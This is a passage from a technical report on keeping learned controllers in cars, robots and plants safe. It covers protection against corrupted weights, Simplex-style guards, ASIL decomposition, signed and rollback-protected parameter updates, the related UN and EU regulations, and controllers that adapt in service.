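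Chen and colleagues tested Ranger on six image classifiers and two steering networks by flipping random bits in intermediate results. In the classifiers, Ranger reduced the share of faults that caused a wrong classification from 14.92% to 0.44%. For the steering networks, they measured the share of faults that caused errors above several thresholds between 15 and 120 degrees. On average, this share fell from 24.98% to 0.49% in a network from Comma.ai and from 20.42% to 7.35% in one from NVIDIA. Ranger added an average of 0.53% to the number of arithmetic operations and about 2.4% to the running time.

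These results do not directly cover wrong weights, because Chen and colleagues assumed that error-correcting codes or similar checks already protected the memory. But the same principle applies. Suppose the two-weight controller has a limit of 4 on its commands. If the top exponent bit of weight a flips, an error of 1 produces a command of 4 instead of an enormous number. The error becomes −3, and the undamaged weight b then halves it to −1.5 and then −0.75. The limit does not help at first against a flipped sign, because the wrong commands start well within it.

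Ranger corrects the values without raising an alarm, so a wrong weight could stay in memory for months. A controller should therefore record how often values exceed the limits. This should be rare in normal operation. In one of the tested networks, only 5 of 50,000 new images produced values beyond the limits.

### Checksums on matrix products

A checksum can test every multiplication in a layer without repeating them all. *Arithmetic-Intensity-Guided Fault Tolerance for Neural Network Inference on GPUs* (2021) describes the usual procedure. Let A contain the weights of a small layer and let B contain two sets of inputs, one in each column:

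- A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4).
- B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8).
- Their product C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).

The check then takes four steps:

1. Add up each column of A, which gives (4, 6).
2. Add up each row of B, which gives (11, 15).
3. Multiply these sums in pairs and add the results: 4 × 11 + 6 × 15 = 134.
4. Add up all the numbers in C: 19 + 22 + 43 + 50 = 134.

If a faulty multiplication changes 43 to 47, the total of C becomes 138 and no longer matches the expected 134. Separate checks for the rows and columns can also locate the error. The second row of C adds up to 97 instead of 93, and the first column adds up to 66 instead of 62, so the number where they meet must be 4 too large.

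The check can detect a changed weight only if the column sums of A were calculated before the change. Suppose the stored weight 3 changes to −3. The rows of C become (19, 22) and (13, 14), which add up to 68. If the controller calculates the column sums from the damaged weights, it gets (−2, 6), and −2 × 11 + 6 × 15 is also 68. The check passes because the controller multiplied the damaged weights correctly. If the controller instead uses column sums that the manufacturer stored with the certified weights, the expected total is still 134, and the check finds the fault. The rule from Lu and colleagues that all columns add up to zero is the same check with a stored sum of zero.

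*Anatomy of High-Performance GEMM with Online Fault Tolerance on GPUs* (2023) traces such checksums back to 1984 and notes that they usually take much less computation than the multiplication they check. For one set of inputs, the digit-recognition layer requires 200,704 multiplications, one per weight. The check requires another 784 multiplications, or about 0.4% more, and some additions. Hari, Sullivan and colleagues (2020) adapted the method to convolutions in *Making Convolutions Resilient via Algorithm-Based Error Detection Techniques*. Their alternative was to run every calculation twice, which doubles the computation.

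These checksums also miss some errors. A wrong weight goes undetected if its input is zero, although it then has no effect on that output. With several sets of inputs, positive and negative values can cancel in the checksum and hide an error that does affect the outputs. The method also works only for multiplication and addition. ReLU needs a separate check, because ReLU(3) + ReLU(−3) is 3, while ReLU(3 − 3) is 0. In networks with 8-bit numbers, the sums need a wider format to avoid overflow. In floating-point arithmetic, the comparison needs a tolerance.

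### Checking the checker

A scan program that has stopped working raises no alarms, so its failure can be mistaken for a healthy network. To detect this, engineers can use a watchdog, a separate timer that raises an alarm if the scan doesn't finish on schedule. They can also include a block with a deliberate error and require the program to find it in every cycle.

Protecting the checker takes fewer resources than protecting the network because the checker is much smaller. Rahaman and colleagues make this argument for *BARE-AI*, whose counters and settings take up only a few kilobytes on the chip, in a type of memory that Rowhammer does not affect. Three copies of the classifier with a majority vote would add less than 4% to the area of even the smallest chip they considered.

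A controller that runs a CRC scan needs three copies of the stored CRCs, because a flipped bit in a stored CRC also causes a mismatch, even when all the weights are correct. It can easily keep them. If OpenPilot's 23.2 MB of weights are split into 4-kilobyte blocks, there are about 5,700 blocks, and one copy of their 32-bit CRCs takes up only 23 kilobytes.

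## What should happen when a check fails, and can a guard replace the check?

A CRC mismatch shows that some weights are wrong, but not what they will make the machine do next. The system has to reach a safe state within the rest of the fault-tolerant time interval. A guard is a conventional safety function that checks, limits or overrides the learned controller's commands. It can act even if no check has found a wrong weight, so some engineers would rely on it alone for safety.

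### Five possible reactions

| Reaction | When it is safe | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | the machine can stop in time and is harmless once stopped | it stops in a bad place or halfway through an action |
| Reload from a protected copy | something else controls the machine meanwhile, and the copy is correct | a broken memory cell corrupts the new weights too |
| Switch to a simpler controller | that controller can still recover from the present state | the command jumps at the moment of switching |
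| Hand over to a person | the person is attentive and has enough time | the person reacts too late |
| Continue with reduced performance | an intact part of the system can do the reduced job | the fault affects that part as well |

A failed check is easy to handle on a press because a stopped ram is harmless, the brake can halt it in a fraction of a second, and a needless stop loses only some production. The controller can therefore stop the press at the first mismatch, without finding out whether the stored CRC itself was wrong.

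A car that stops in the fast lane may be in more danger than one that drives on for ten seconds to reach the shoulder. The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted its first rules for driverless cars on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Countries have six months to object (United Nations, 2026). Under these rules, a car that cannot continue must reach a "mitigated risk condition". SAE, an engineering association, commented that the draft did not require manufacturers to report a car that reached this condition in an unsafe place, and did not define an unsafe place (GlobalAutoRegs, *Annex 3-Failure to achieve an MRC*, 2026). Under that draft, a car that stopped on a railway crossing could count as having reached the condition successfully.

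Stopping can also upset a chemical process. In a reactor that produces heat, switching everything off stops the stirrer and the cooling pump while the reaction continues. Engineers therefore choose a fail position for each valve, typically closed for fuel and open for cooling water. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, recommends defining an approved exit state for robots that lose permission partway through an action, and testing them by withdrawing permission at random moments. Losing permission differs from a memory fault, but the same test would work for a CRC mismatch.

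*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes the staged responses used in nuclear plants. A control system runs the reactor, a limitation system pulls it back if it drifts too far, and a disruptive shutdown is the last resort. A refinery could similarly switch from the network to a PID controller and leave the interlocks to stop the process if that fails.

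Handing control to a person works better for slow industrial processes than for cars, because the fastest steering faults leave a driver little more than a second to react.

### Reloading and switching

Reading OpenPilot's 23.2 MB of weights from flash at an assumed 100 MB/s takes 0.23 seconds, during which a car at 120 kilometres an hour travels almost 8 metres. If every 4-kilobyte block has its own CRC, the controller can reload only the bad block, which takes about 0.04 milliseconds. A full reload of a network with a billion 16-bit parameters would take 20 seconds, so something else would have to drive the car during the reload.

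The controller should check the block again after reloading it. If the same block soon fails again, the memory is probably damaged and further reloads won't help. Reloading also fails if the protected copy is the wrong version or an intruder has altered it. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes a stronger defense against intrusions. The network runs in a virtual machine, which is an isolated software environment. A small program outside the virtual machine can shut it down and restore a trusted backup, and hostile software inside cannot reach that program.

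Reloading the correct weights does not undo the effects of the wrong ones. By the time the reload finishes, the car may be at the edge of its lane and heading out, a situation that may have been rare in the certified network's tests. If the network keeps a running memory, that memory may also contain wrong values.

Switching to a PID controller can cause a sudden change in the command. If the network was holding a valve at 60%, a PID controller that starts with no error and a running sum of zero will command 0% and abruptly close the valve. Engineers normally avoid this by setting the sum so that the first PID command equals the last command in use. After a parameter fault, however, that last command came from a damaged network, so a command from before the start of the last clean memory scan is a better starting point, provided the plant's conditions have not changed much since.

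### How a guard works

The usual design is the Simplex architecture, which pairs a capable controller that nobody has proved safe with a simple one that engineers can verify. It works in four steps:

1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The guard measures the state of the machine and calculates whether the simple controller could still make it safe if the machine followed this command until the next check.
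3. If it could, the guard passes the command on. If not, the simple controller takes over.
4. The guard returns control to the network only when the machine is well inside the safe region.

The safe region contains the states from which the simple controller can recover, and it excludes some states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. Nesti and colleagues tested this on a rod that a motor balances upright. The simple controller can catch the rod only while it leans a little, so the switch has to happen before it leans too far. They calculated that limit mathematically. For a small wheeled rover, whose surroundings are harder to model, they set limits on speed and on the distance to obstacles instead. The fallback prevented failures in both systems.

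*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the simple controller does not have to do the network's job. A car's fallback only has to stop the car safely, even if it cannot find the destination. A guard can also leave the network in control and reject or change only dangerous commands, for example by reducing a 30-degree steering request to 5 degrees.

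The fourth step needs a margin because if the guard switches at the same limit in both directions, the two controllers may alternate rapidly, which Nesti and colleagues warn can make the machine unstable. The network must also be unable to override the guard. If a "road clear" message from the network can cancel the braking, a flipped bit that causes a false message can cancel it too.

### A braking example

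Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle and a wrong weight may make the network accelerate. The guard has to start braking while the gap is at least

vR + ½aR² + (v + aR)²/(2b)

Here v is the speed and R is the reaction time, which includes the wait for the next check and the time the brakes take to build pressure. a is the strongest acceleration the network can command, and b is the deceleration under braking. The first two terms give the distance covered before the brakes work, and the last gives the braking distance from the higher speed.

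Suppose a car is travelling at 72 kilometres an hour, so v is 20 metres a second. Let the delay before braking, R, be 0.5 seconds, the acceleration during that delay, a, be 3 m/s², and the braking deceleration, b, be 4 m/s². The value of b comes from a proposed entry on fallback in the UN rules, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139* (2026). The car covers 10.4 metres before it starts to brake, reaches 21.5 metres a second, and needs another 57.8 metres to stop. The guard must therefore act about 68 metres before the point where the car has to stop.

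| Speed | Gap with R = 0.5 s, b = 4 m/s² | Gap with R = 1.5 s, b = 4 m/s² | Gap with R = 0.5 s, b = 8 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 km/h | 22 m | 45 m | 14 m |
| 72 km/h | 68 m | 108 m | 39 m |
| 108 km/h | 139 m | 197 m | 77 m |

If the guard does not intervene until the gap is 50 metres, braking at 4 m/s² will no longer prevent a collision, and the car will hit the obstacle at about 43 kilometres an hour unless it brakes harder.

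The same formula gives the maximum speed at which the car can continue with reduced performance. If the guard's sensor has a range of only 40 metres, the car has to stay below about 52 kilometres an hour.

The guard also has parameters. In the usual 32-bit format, one flipped bit can change b from 4 to 16, which reduces the calculated gap from 68 to 25 metres. But the guard has only a few constants, and engineers can protect them like any other calibration data, with redundant storage and plausibility checks.

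### Should all the safety rest on the guard?

If the guard alone keeps people safe, the network needs no safety integrity level. ISO 26262 rates such a component QM, for quality management, meaning that ordinary good development is enough. Bloomfield and Rushby come close to this position in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025). They would treat AI components as untrusted black boxes and check them from outside at runtime, because they think attempts to make the AI itself trustworthy rarely give credible assurance. The position is also commercially attractive. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) aims to let unmanned aircraft gain improved complex functions without recertifying the whole aircraft, because assured monitors constrain those functions.

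On this view, safety doesn't depend on the parameter check, but the check is still useful because a damaged network would trigger the guard often and keep stopping the machine.

The objection to replacing the check with a guard is that a guard can act only on what it senses. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) states this as a theorem: a guard must make the same decision in any two situations that give it the same measurements. To never accept a dangerous command, it must therefore reject every command that would be dangerous in any situation consistent with its measurements. If a guard relies on a simple radar that cannot distinguish a stopped lorry from a metal sign above the road, it must brake for both or for neither. Braking for every sign makes the car unusable and risks rear-end collisions.

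A guard on the motor drive has the same limit if it relies on the network's estimate of the rotor angle.

In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) use a driving example to argue that a network with a QM rating can still cause harm. A perception network wrongly classifies a road as suitable for hands-off driving, and the driver lets go of the wheel when the car still needs steering. They rated the function QM under ISO 26262 because the driver remains responsible. They then analysed it under the standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction, and found a risk of severe injury that drivers could normally, but not always, avoid.

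The example is weaker than it looks because its QM rating may have been too lenient. In ISO 26262's table, a hazard with those grades is rated QM only if the driving situation is rare, and in more common situations it would be ASIL A or B. The remedy that Abbaspour and colleagues propose, using different kinds of sensing to confirm that the car is on a permitted road, also amounts to a better guard. Still, they show that a developer must establish what the guard can detect before giving the network a QM rating.

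### An industrial robot

A guard can often measure what it needs to protect people near a robot arm. Under the technical specification ISO/TS 15066, one approach is to measure the distance to the nearest person and slow or stop the robot if it becomes too small. *Towards Risk Modeling for Collaborative AI* (2021) explains that the protected zone grows with the robot's speed. Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres a second, and the robot moves at 1 metre a second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and takes 0.3 seconds to stop. In those 0.4 seconds the person covers 0.64 metres and the robot 0.25, so they need to be about 0.9 metres apart, plus an allowance for measurement errors, whatever the network's weights are.

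Real installations already have such conventional layers. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (2026) describes a robot cell with enforced speed limits and an emergency-stop circuit on a separate safety controller. The circuit halts all motion within a rated time, whatever the AI commands.

Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, built a more elaborate architecture for the manufacturer Hitachi. In its *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production*, a simulated arm has to move a workpiece while a worker enters its space in different ways. A network trained by trial and error plans the arm's motion. An "AI Safety Envelope" surrounds the network with measures that the institute classes as self-protecting, self-monitoring and self-checking. *Architectural Mitigation of Control AI Risk Factors for Safe Human-Robot-Collaboration* (Kreutz, Beck and colleagues, 2026) sets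 out the underlying method, which starts from a list of AI risk factors and derives a measure for each.

The institute ran 10,000 simulated scenarios. Each measure raised the share that ended safely, and combining them all raised it further. The envelope sometimes intervened when the network would have finished safely without it, but the institute considers the lost productivity acceptable.

These results support using several measures, but they don't show that a guard alone is enough to support the safety claim. Adding measures made the robot safer, so no single measure had caught every dangerous motion. The scenarios also varied the worker's behaviour, so they are better evidence about a planner's ordinary mistakes than about a corrupted weight. The distance monitor is a more convincing example of a guard that could be enough alone, because engineers can calculate its limits in advance.

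Guarding a robot is harder when it works closely with people, because a distance monitor forbids contact and would stop the robot from handing someone a tool. *Human-Robot Gym* (2023) describes a guard that calculates everywhere the robot and the person could move and slows the robot to 5 mm/s before contact. A single action from the network can last 200 milliseconds, in which a walking person covers 0.32 metres, so the guard repeats its check during the action. If a check fails, the robot follows the last trajectory that passed. Such a guard wouldn't detect a network opening the gripper and dropping a heavy part on someone's foot unless engineers added a rule about the gripper.

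A robot's guard can therefore replace the parameter check as a safety measure against collisions if the guard has its own safety-rated sensing. Every other hazard that the network can cause needs its own rule, or the safety claim will still depend partly on the network.

### Automated driving

A car's guard has to find the obstacle before it can apply the braking formula, so it cannot rely on a fence or a marked zone. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish systems whose guards engineers can assure, such as a robot in a "virtual cage", from self-driving cars, whose guards they do not consider assured in this sense. In their 2025 paper, they accept that a guard may need AI to perceive the road. Such a guard has its own large set of weights, which need protection at the guard's integrity level.

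Bloomfield and Rushby also describe the 2018 collision in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification and recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. At roughly 70 kilometres an hour, the car was more than 100 metres away at first detection, which was far enough to stop gently. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 23 metres away, too close to stop even with hard braking. A braking guard that relied on the same software to recognise the danger would have been just as late. A simple sensor that looked only for objects already in the lane might not have helped much either, because the pedestrian was crossing from the side.

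OpenPilot's own checks have a similar blind spot, since its planning software seldom rejected the paths produced by faults in the most important weights.

A guard does not always need sensing as capable as the network's, though. To avoid a collision, it has to detect that something is in the way, which is easier than identifying it. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) moves the guard to the perception stage, where it can work with the network instead of only checking the final command.

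Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) propose "certified control" because complex perception makes even a monitor hard to verify. In the design by Chow, Richmond and colleagues, the monitor does no perception. The main controller has to supply evidence that its command is safe, such as cryptographically signed sensor readings, and the monitor checks that evidence. For example, laser measurements that reach the road surface all the way along the lane could show that the lane is empty. If a wrong weight makes the network miss a lorry, the network cannot produce those measurements, and the car brakes. This is a promising way to keep the monitor small, but it is hard to imagine equally simple evidence that a traffic light is green or that a police officer is waving the car through.

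With current designs, the safety claim has to depend partly on the driving network, at least for traffic rules, steering and judging what other people will do. A guard reduces the number of ways a wrong weight can kill someone, but it cannot replace the parameter check.

### Two copies of one network

Another option is to run the network on two computers with separate memories and compare the outputs. If the sign of weight *a* in the two-weight controller flips in one copy, then for an error of 1, one computer commands 0.5 and the other −0.5, so the comparison detects the fault. A CRC on each copy can then identify the corrupted one, or a third copy can outvote it.

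If training had produced a = −0.5, both computers would command −0.5 and the comparison would pass. Both copies contain every training fault, so the second copy adds no support for the safety claim S(θ*).

Training a second network separately helps with some of these faults, but it is hard to know how many. Suppose each network misses one pedestrian in 1,000. If the misses were independent, both would miss the same pedestrian once in a million encounters. But if a tenth of each network's misses happen when it is too dark for either to detect the pedestrian, both miss the same pedestrian at least once in 10,000 encounters. Confirming the one-in-a-million rate with 95% confidence would take about three million encounters without a joint miss. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that developers cannot validate the assumption that failures are independent.

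Comparing two different networks is also worse at exposing memory faults than comparing two identical copies. Identical copies can be made to produce bit-identical outputs, so any difference indicates a fault. Because different networks always disagree slightly, comparing them requires a tolerance, which can let small errors go undetected.

### Dividing a safety requirement

ISO 26262 lets developers divide a strict requirement between two parts of a system, a step called ASIL decomposition. An ASIL D requirement can become two ASIL B requirements, or one ASIL D requirement and one with only a QM rating. Sari and Reuss (2019) explain in *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* that the parts must be sufficiently independent and that each must be able to achieve the safety goal by itself. Otherwise, both keep the original rating.

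Two copies of one network do not qualify, because a single training fault makes both fail. In practice, the two parts nearly always have different designs, according to the slides *Experience with ASIL Decomposition* (2011).

The conditions allow an ASIL D guard with a QM network if the guard can achieve the safety goal alone, as a distance monitor can for collisions with a robot arm. If a car's guard cannot recognise a red light, it cannot achieve the goal of stopping at one, so the network keeps the full grade for that goal.

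Decomposition also does not relax the hardware targets. D'Ambrosio and Debouk, who helped develop the standard, write in *ASIL Decomposition* (2013) that decomposition concerns systematic failures and is not meant to lower the grade of hardware for random ones. If a driving network and a second channel, each rated ASIL B, share an ASIL D goal, the hardware behind the goal still has to meet the 10 FIT target, and the checks on parameter memory count towards meeting it.

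A guard can easily lose its independence from the network by sharing hardware or inputs with it. Nesti and colleagues run the network and the guard on one chip with strong software barriers between them. These barriers stop a bug or an intruder from spreading, but a voltage drop could still corrupt both sides. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends that safeguards use partly independent observations and models, so that one corrupted sensor or map cannot make them all fail. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives a shared input stream as an example of this weakness. A guard that reads the network's scaled temperature instead of the raw sensor has the same weakness, because one wrong preprocessing constant would give both a wrong temperature.

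## How is the certified version kept through updates and learning in service?

Manufacturers keep improving their networks after release, so one machine may run several certified versions in its lifetime. Each update has to replace one certified set of parameters with another without installing a wrong or altered file. Some controllers also change their own parameters during operation, so there is no fixed file to check them against.

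### One parameter file from release to use

Suppose a carmaker releases a parameter file of 23.2 MB, the size of OpenPilot's weights, after an assessor has tested the final converted form.

| Step | What it proves | What it trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | the file is the one from which someone calculated the hash | the reference hash |
| Digital signature | the holder of the private key approved this exact file | the secrecy of the key, and the choice of file |
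| Delivery over a secure connection | the file came from the manufacturer's server | the server |
| Verification in the car | the signature matches the car's public key | the public key and the checking program |
| Secure start-up | every item in the chain had a valid signature when the car started | the first program and its key, in read-only memory |
| Remote attestation | the car loaded the items it reported | the chip that signs the report, and the program that measures the items |
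| Rollback protection | the file is not older than the last accepted version | a counter that nobody can turn back |

None of these steps supports the safety claim. A signature proves where a file came from and that nobody has changed it since, but it is equally valid if the network is unsafe.

A signature needs two related keys. The manufacturer signs with a private key, and each car checks with a public key that cannot produce signatures. RSA, a widely used method, works like this with very small numbers:

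1. The manufacturer chooses two prime numbers, 5 and 11, and publishes their product, 55, together with the exponent 3.
2. From the primes it calculates a private exponent, 27, because 3 × 27 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 × 10.
3. To sign a file whose hash is 7, it divides 7²⁷ by 55 and keeps the remainder, 28.
4. The car divides 28³ by 55, gets a remainder of 7, and compares this with the hash of the file it received.

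An altered file with a hash of 8 fails the comparison. To sign that file, an intruder would need the exponent 27, and finding it requires the two primes. They are easy to find for 55, but the products in common use have 617 digits and are much harder to factor.

An intruder can also get a malicious update accepted without breaking the cryptography. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), which covers vehicle cybersecurity, lists among the threats stolen signing keys and software altered before an otherwise intact update process. The manufacturer can keep the key in a tamper-resistant device and require two people to approve each signature. The signing system should also refuse any file whose hash differs from the one the assessor recorded before the tests.

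### Secure start-up and attestation

In a secure start-up, a small program in read-only memory checks the signature of the next program, which checks the one after it, and so on. This chain was designed for programs and may end before it reaches the weights. If the driving software opens the weights as an ordinary data file, the car can run an altered network even though all its programs are genuine. The last program in the chain therefore has to check the parameters too, preferably after they are copied into working memory, to catch copying errors as well.

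At an assumed 200 MB/s, hashing OpenPilot's weights takes about 0.12 seconds. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters would take 10 seconds, which a driver may not accept. The manufacturer could instead sign a list of hashes, one per block, and let the car check each block as it loads.

Remote attestation lets a server find out what a car has loaded. At start-up, the car hashes each item before using it and combines the result with the value in a protected register:

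new register value = hash(old register value, hash of the item)

The final register value depends on every item and their order. The server sends a random number, and a protected chip signs that number together with the register value. The random number prevents an intruder from replaying an earlier report. The server then compares the register value with the one it expects for that car.

The report describes the car's state at the start of the journey. A bit that flips an hour later does not change the register, so the car still needs the memory scans that run during driving.

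### Reinstalling an old version

The signature on an old software version remains valid even after the manufacturer finds a dangerous fault in that version. UNECE's threat list includes a replay attack that downgrades a control unit's software. To prevent this, the manufacturer puts a version number in the signed data, and the car refuses any version numbered below a counter that can only go up.

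The counter can interfere with legitimate repairs, because a car may need to return to its previous version if an update fails halfway. To allow this, the car can keep both versions in separate memory areas and raise the counter only after the new one has started and passed its checks.

The Airbus A320 recall is a harder case, because the fix was to reinstall the earlier software, L103+, which a strict version counter would have rejected. A manufacturer using such a counter would have to sign L103+ again under a higher version number and state in the release records that both numbers refer to identical contents covered by one safety assessment.

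### Signing formats and long service lives

A trained network often comes as several files, including weights, preprocessing constants and settings, and replacing just one of them may make the network unsafe. In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a tool and an open format for signing models. The tool hashes every file, puts the hashes in a list and signs the list, so a mixture of old and new files fails the check. The signature goes in a separate file and leaves the weights unchanged. The manufacturer still has to make the machine refuse unsigned models, because the format doesn't do this.

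Signatures also have to stay secure for as long as the equipment is in service. A machine built in 2026 for 20 years of service would still trust the same public key in 2046. If that is an RSA key, a large quantum computer could find the primes behind it and be used to forge signatures. In August 2024, the US standards agency NIST published signature standards that should resist quantum computers, and later that year it proposed ending the use of RSA and similar methods after 2035. UNECE's threat list already includes cryptographic algorithms that will soon be deprecated and short keys with long periods of validity.

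Quantum-resistant signatures are longer than older ones, but the extra length is rarely a problem for a parameter file. One version of ML-DSA, a NIST standard, needs 3,309 bytes where a common older method needs 64, and the parameter file itself is 23.2 MB. The checking program and public key are a harder problem because they are in read-only memory, where nobody can replace them later. Manufacturers of long-lived equipment should therefore build in a quantum-resistant check from the start.

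LMS, an older alternative, relies only on a hash function. Each of its one-time keys may sign only one file. A set of 1,024 keys would last 85 years at one release a month, but if the manufacturer accidentally used a key twice, an intruder might be able to forge a signature.

### Rules for road vehicles

UN Regulation 156 covers software updates in cars, lorries, trailers and tractors. It doesn't mention neural networks, but under the definitions reproduced in Glama's *UN Regulation No. 156*, software includes digital data and updates include changes to configuration parameters. A new set of weights therefore counts as an update.

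The manufacturer must be able to identify every software version and its "integrity validation data", such as a checksum or hash, and verify that a vehicle's components have the right versions. It must also identify which other systems an update could affect. A plain checksum satisfies the definition but gives no protection against an intruder. Intecs Solutions' *R156* (2021), an engineering company's overview, covers the separate requirements to protect the authenticity and integrity of updates and to handle failed updates safely.

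The regulation also introduces the RXSWIN, an identification number for all the software relevant to one type approval, such as the approval for steering. Under the 2021 text, the manufacturer has to change this number only when new software leads to a new or extended approval. Two cars with the same number can therefore have different weights. An assessor also needs the hashes in the manufacturer's records to support the identity claim.

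The UN's vehicle forum adopted the "01 series" revision of the RXSWIN rules in November 2025 by 42 votes to none, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*. In May 2026, GlobalAutoRegs listed a proposal to add software identification to 13 regulations, including those for braking, steering and driver assistance. A later revision of the proposal, GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposed changes to GRVA/2026/27*, removes the cybersecurity regulation from the list and drops a requirement that automated lane-keeping and driver-assistance systems comply with the 01 series.

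UN Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to assess the risk from every threat on its list. One listed threat is the falsification of configuration parameters for key functions such as brakes, which comes close to describing altered weights. The manufacturer must also monitor vehicles in use for attacks, keep data that help investigators analyse those attacks, and report to the authority at least once a year. The regulation does not apply to tractors, so a tractor with a learned steering controller can fall under the update rules but not the cybersecurity rules.

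ISO 24089 is a voluntary standard for software updates in road vehicles. The Vehicle Certification Agency, Britain's approval authority, describes it in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* as the closest standard to Regulation 156. An April 2026 proposal for non-binding guidance on the regulation, GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026), also refers to it. Updates that follow these rules must still be evaluated for functional safety, and *Analysis on Impact of SUMS(R156) Update on Functional Safety* describes many technical challenges in doing so under ISO 26262.

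### Rules for machinery and process plants

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. Its safety requirements nearly make parameter integrity a legal duty. They state that a machine's parameters "shall not change in an uncontrolled way" if the change could be hazardous, and they repeat this rule for power failures and fluctuations, which can corrupt working memory. The rule does not mention neural networks, but it fits their weights well.

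The manufacturer also has to:

- identify software and data critical for safety and protect them against accidental or intentional corruption
- make the machine identify its safety-relevant software at any time
- make the machine collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration, whether legitimate or not
- enable a log of interventions and safety software versions for five years after each upload

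Machines with "self-evolving behaviour" must also stay within their defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct them at all times. If software performs a safety function, the machine must record data on its safety-related decisions and keep that data for a year.

A European Parliament summary lists self-evolving safety components that use machine learning among the products that need an outside assessor. On a plain reading, a network that no longer learns in service is not self-evolving, so a manufacturer might avoid this obligation by freezing the parameters.

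iTeh Standards explains that a substantial digital modification that affects safety requires a new conformity assessment. A factory that retrains a robot's network on its own data could therefore take on the manufacturer's duties, unless the manufacturer planned for the change.

The EU's AI Act now places few direct requirements on cars and machines. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery into the same group as road vehicles, for which sector laws are to set most of the requirements. The European Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation. These must apply by 2 August 2028 and should reflect the Act's rules on topics such as robustness, cybersecurity and logging.

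The Act can still apply directly to a process plant. AI safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity count as high-risk, and the duties for them begin on 2 December 2027. These duties include making the system resilient to faults and to attempts to alter it.

People may dispute whether a learned controller is a "safety component". The 2026 amendment explains that systems intended only to optimise performance do not perform a safety function. But its definition of the term also includes any component whose failure endangers people or property. A network meant only to save fuel in a heating plant could meet this condition if a wrong command can overheat a boiler.

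Systems of a type already on the market before the deadline are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. If authorities count retraining as a significant change, the exemption could encourage a plant to keep an outdated network.

Plant operators also have non-binding guidance from nine government agencies in seven countries. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) covers AI in the systems that run physical processes. In an accompanying summary, CISA warns that models of a process can drift over time and that AI may lead to safety procedures being bypassed. Drift is a problem even if every stored bit is correct, because the plant may have changed since training.

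### What has to be reassessed after retraining?

Changing one training example can alter every parameter. Suppose an engineer fits the formula u = w·x + c to three examples, in which inputs of 0, 1 and 2 should give outputs of 0, 1 and 2. The best fit is w = 1 and c = 0. If the engineer changes only the last output, from 2 to 2.3, the best fit becomes w = 1.15 and c = −0.05. Both parameters change, and so does the formula's output for an input of 0, even though the example for that input did not change.

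In a conventional lookup table, the engineer could correct the entry for 2 without changing the entries for 0 and 1. Change-impact analysis relies on confining changes in this way, which retraining a neural network prevents.

| Evidence | After a local code patch | After retraining with the same network structure |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes, signatures and stored CRCs | replace | replace |
| Proofs about outputs | repeat where the patch has an effect | repeat all |
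| Closed-loop tests | repeat for affected functions, plus a sample of others | repeat across the whole range of use |
| Fault injection | repeat for affected functions | repeat, because different bits may be dangerous |
| Normal ranges and stored test outputs | usually keep | calculate again |
| Failure-rate budget for parameter memory | keep if the memory is unchanged | keep if it counts every fault as dangerous |
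| Guard | keep if its assumptions still hold | keep if its assumptions still hold |

As the last two rows show, retraining doesn't invalidate measures that don't depend on the meaning of the weights. A failure-rate budget that counted only 2.6% of faults as dangerous, however, would need new measurements after every retraining.

A new version can have a better average score and still fail in situations the old one handled. Suppose the old network fails in 100 of 10,000 recorded situations and the new one fails in 70. The new one may have fixed 50 failures and introduced 20. Before accepting the new network, engineers need to examine those 20 and then run it in a closed loop.

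*UN Regulation No 156* (UNECE, 2021) lists three questions for deciding whether an update affects a vehicle's approval. One is whether existing test results still cover the vehicle. For a retrained driving network, the manufacturer should assume they don't until a comparison shows otherwise.

### Controllers that learn in service

An adaptive controller changes some of its parameters while it runs. Let θ(t) be its parameters at step t and d(t) the data it has just measured. A learning rule L calculates the next change:

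θ(t+1) = θ(t) + L(θ(t), d(t)), limited to a permitted range B

The old identity claim, θ′ = θ*, is now false by design. The manufacturer can replace it with three claims:

- The starting parameters, the learning rule and the range B are the certified ones.
- The parameters have always stayed within B.
- A logged history shows that every change followed from the rule and the recorded data.

The safety claim also has to cover switching between the settings in B, because proving that each setting is safe by itself may not be enough. Suppose a machine has two errors, p and q. With setting 1, the next p is 2q and the next q is 0. With setting 2, the next q is 2p and the next p is 0. Either setting used alone removes both errors within two steps. But if q starts at 1 and the controller alternates between the settings, starting with setting 1, the errors become p = 2, q = 4, p = 8 and so on.

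The two-weight controller doesn't have this problem if both weights stay between 0.4 and 1. Every step then reduces the error by at least 40%, even if the weights change each time. If a flipped bit changes a weight from 0.5 to −0.5, the range check catches it. A change from 0.5 to 0.75 passes that check, but the proof still holds because it applies to any weights in the range.

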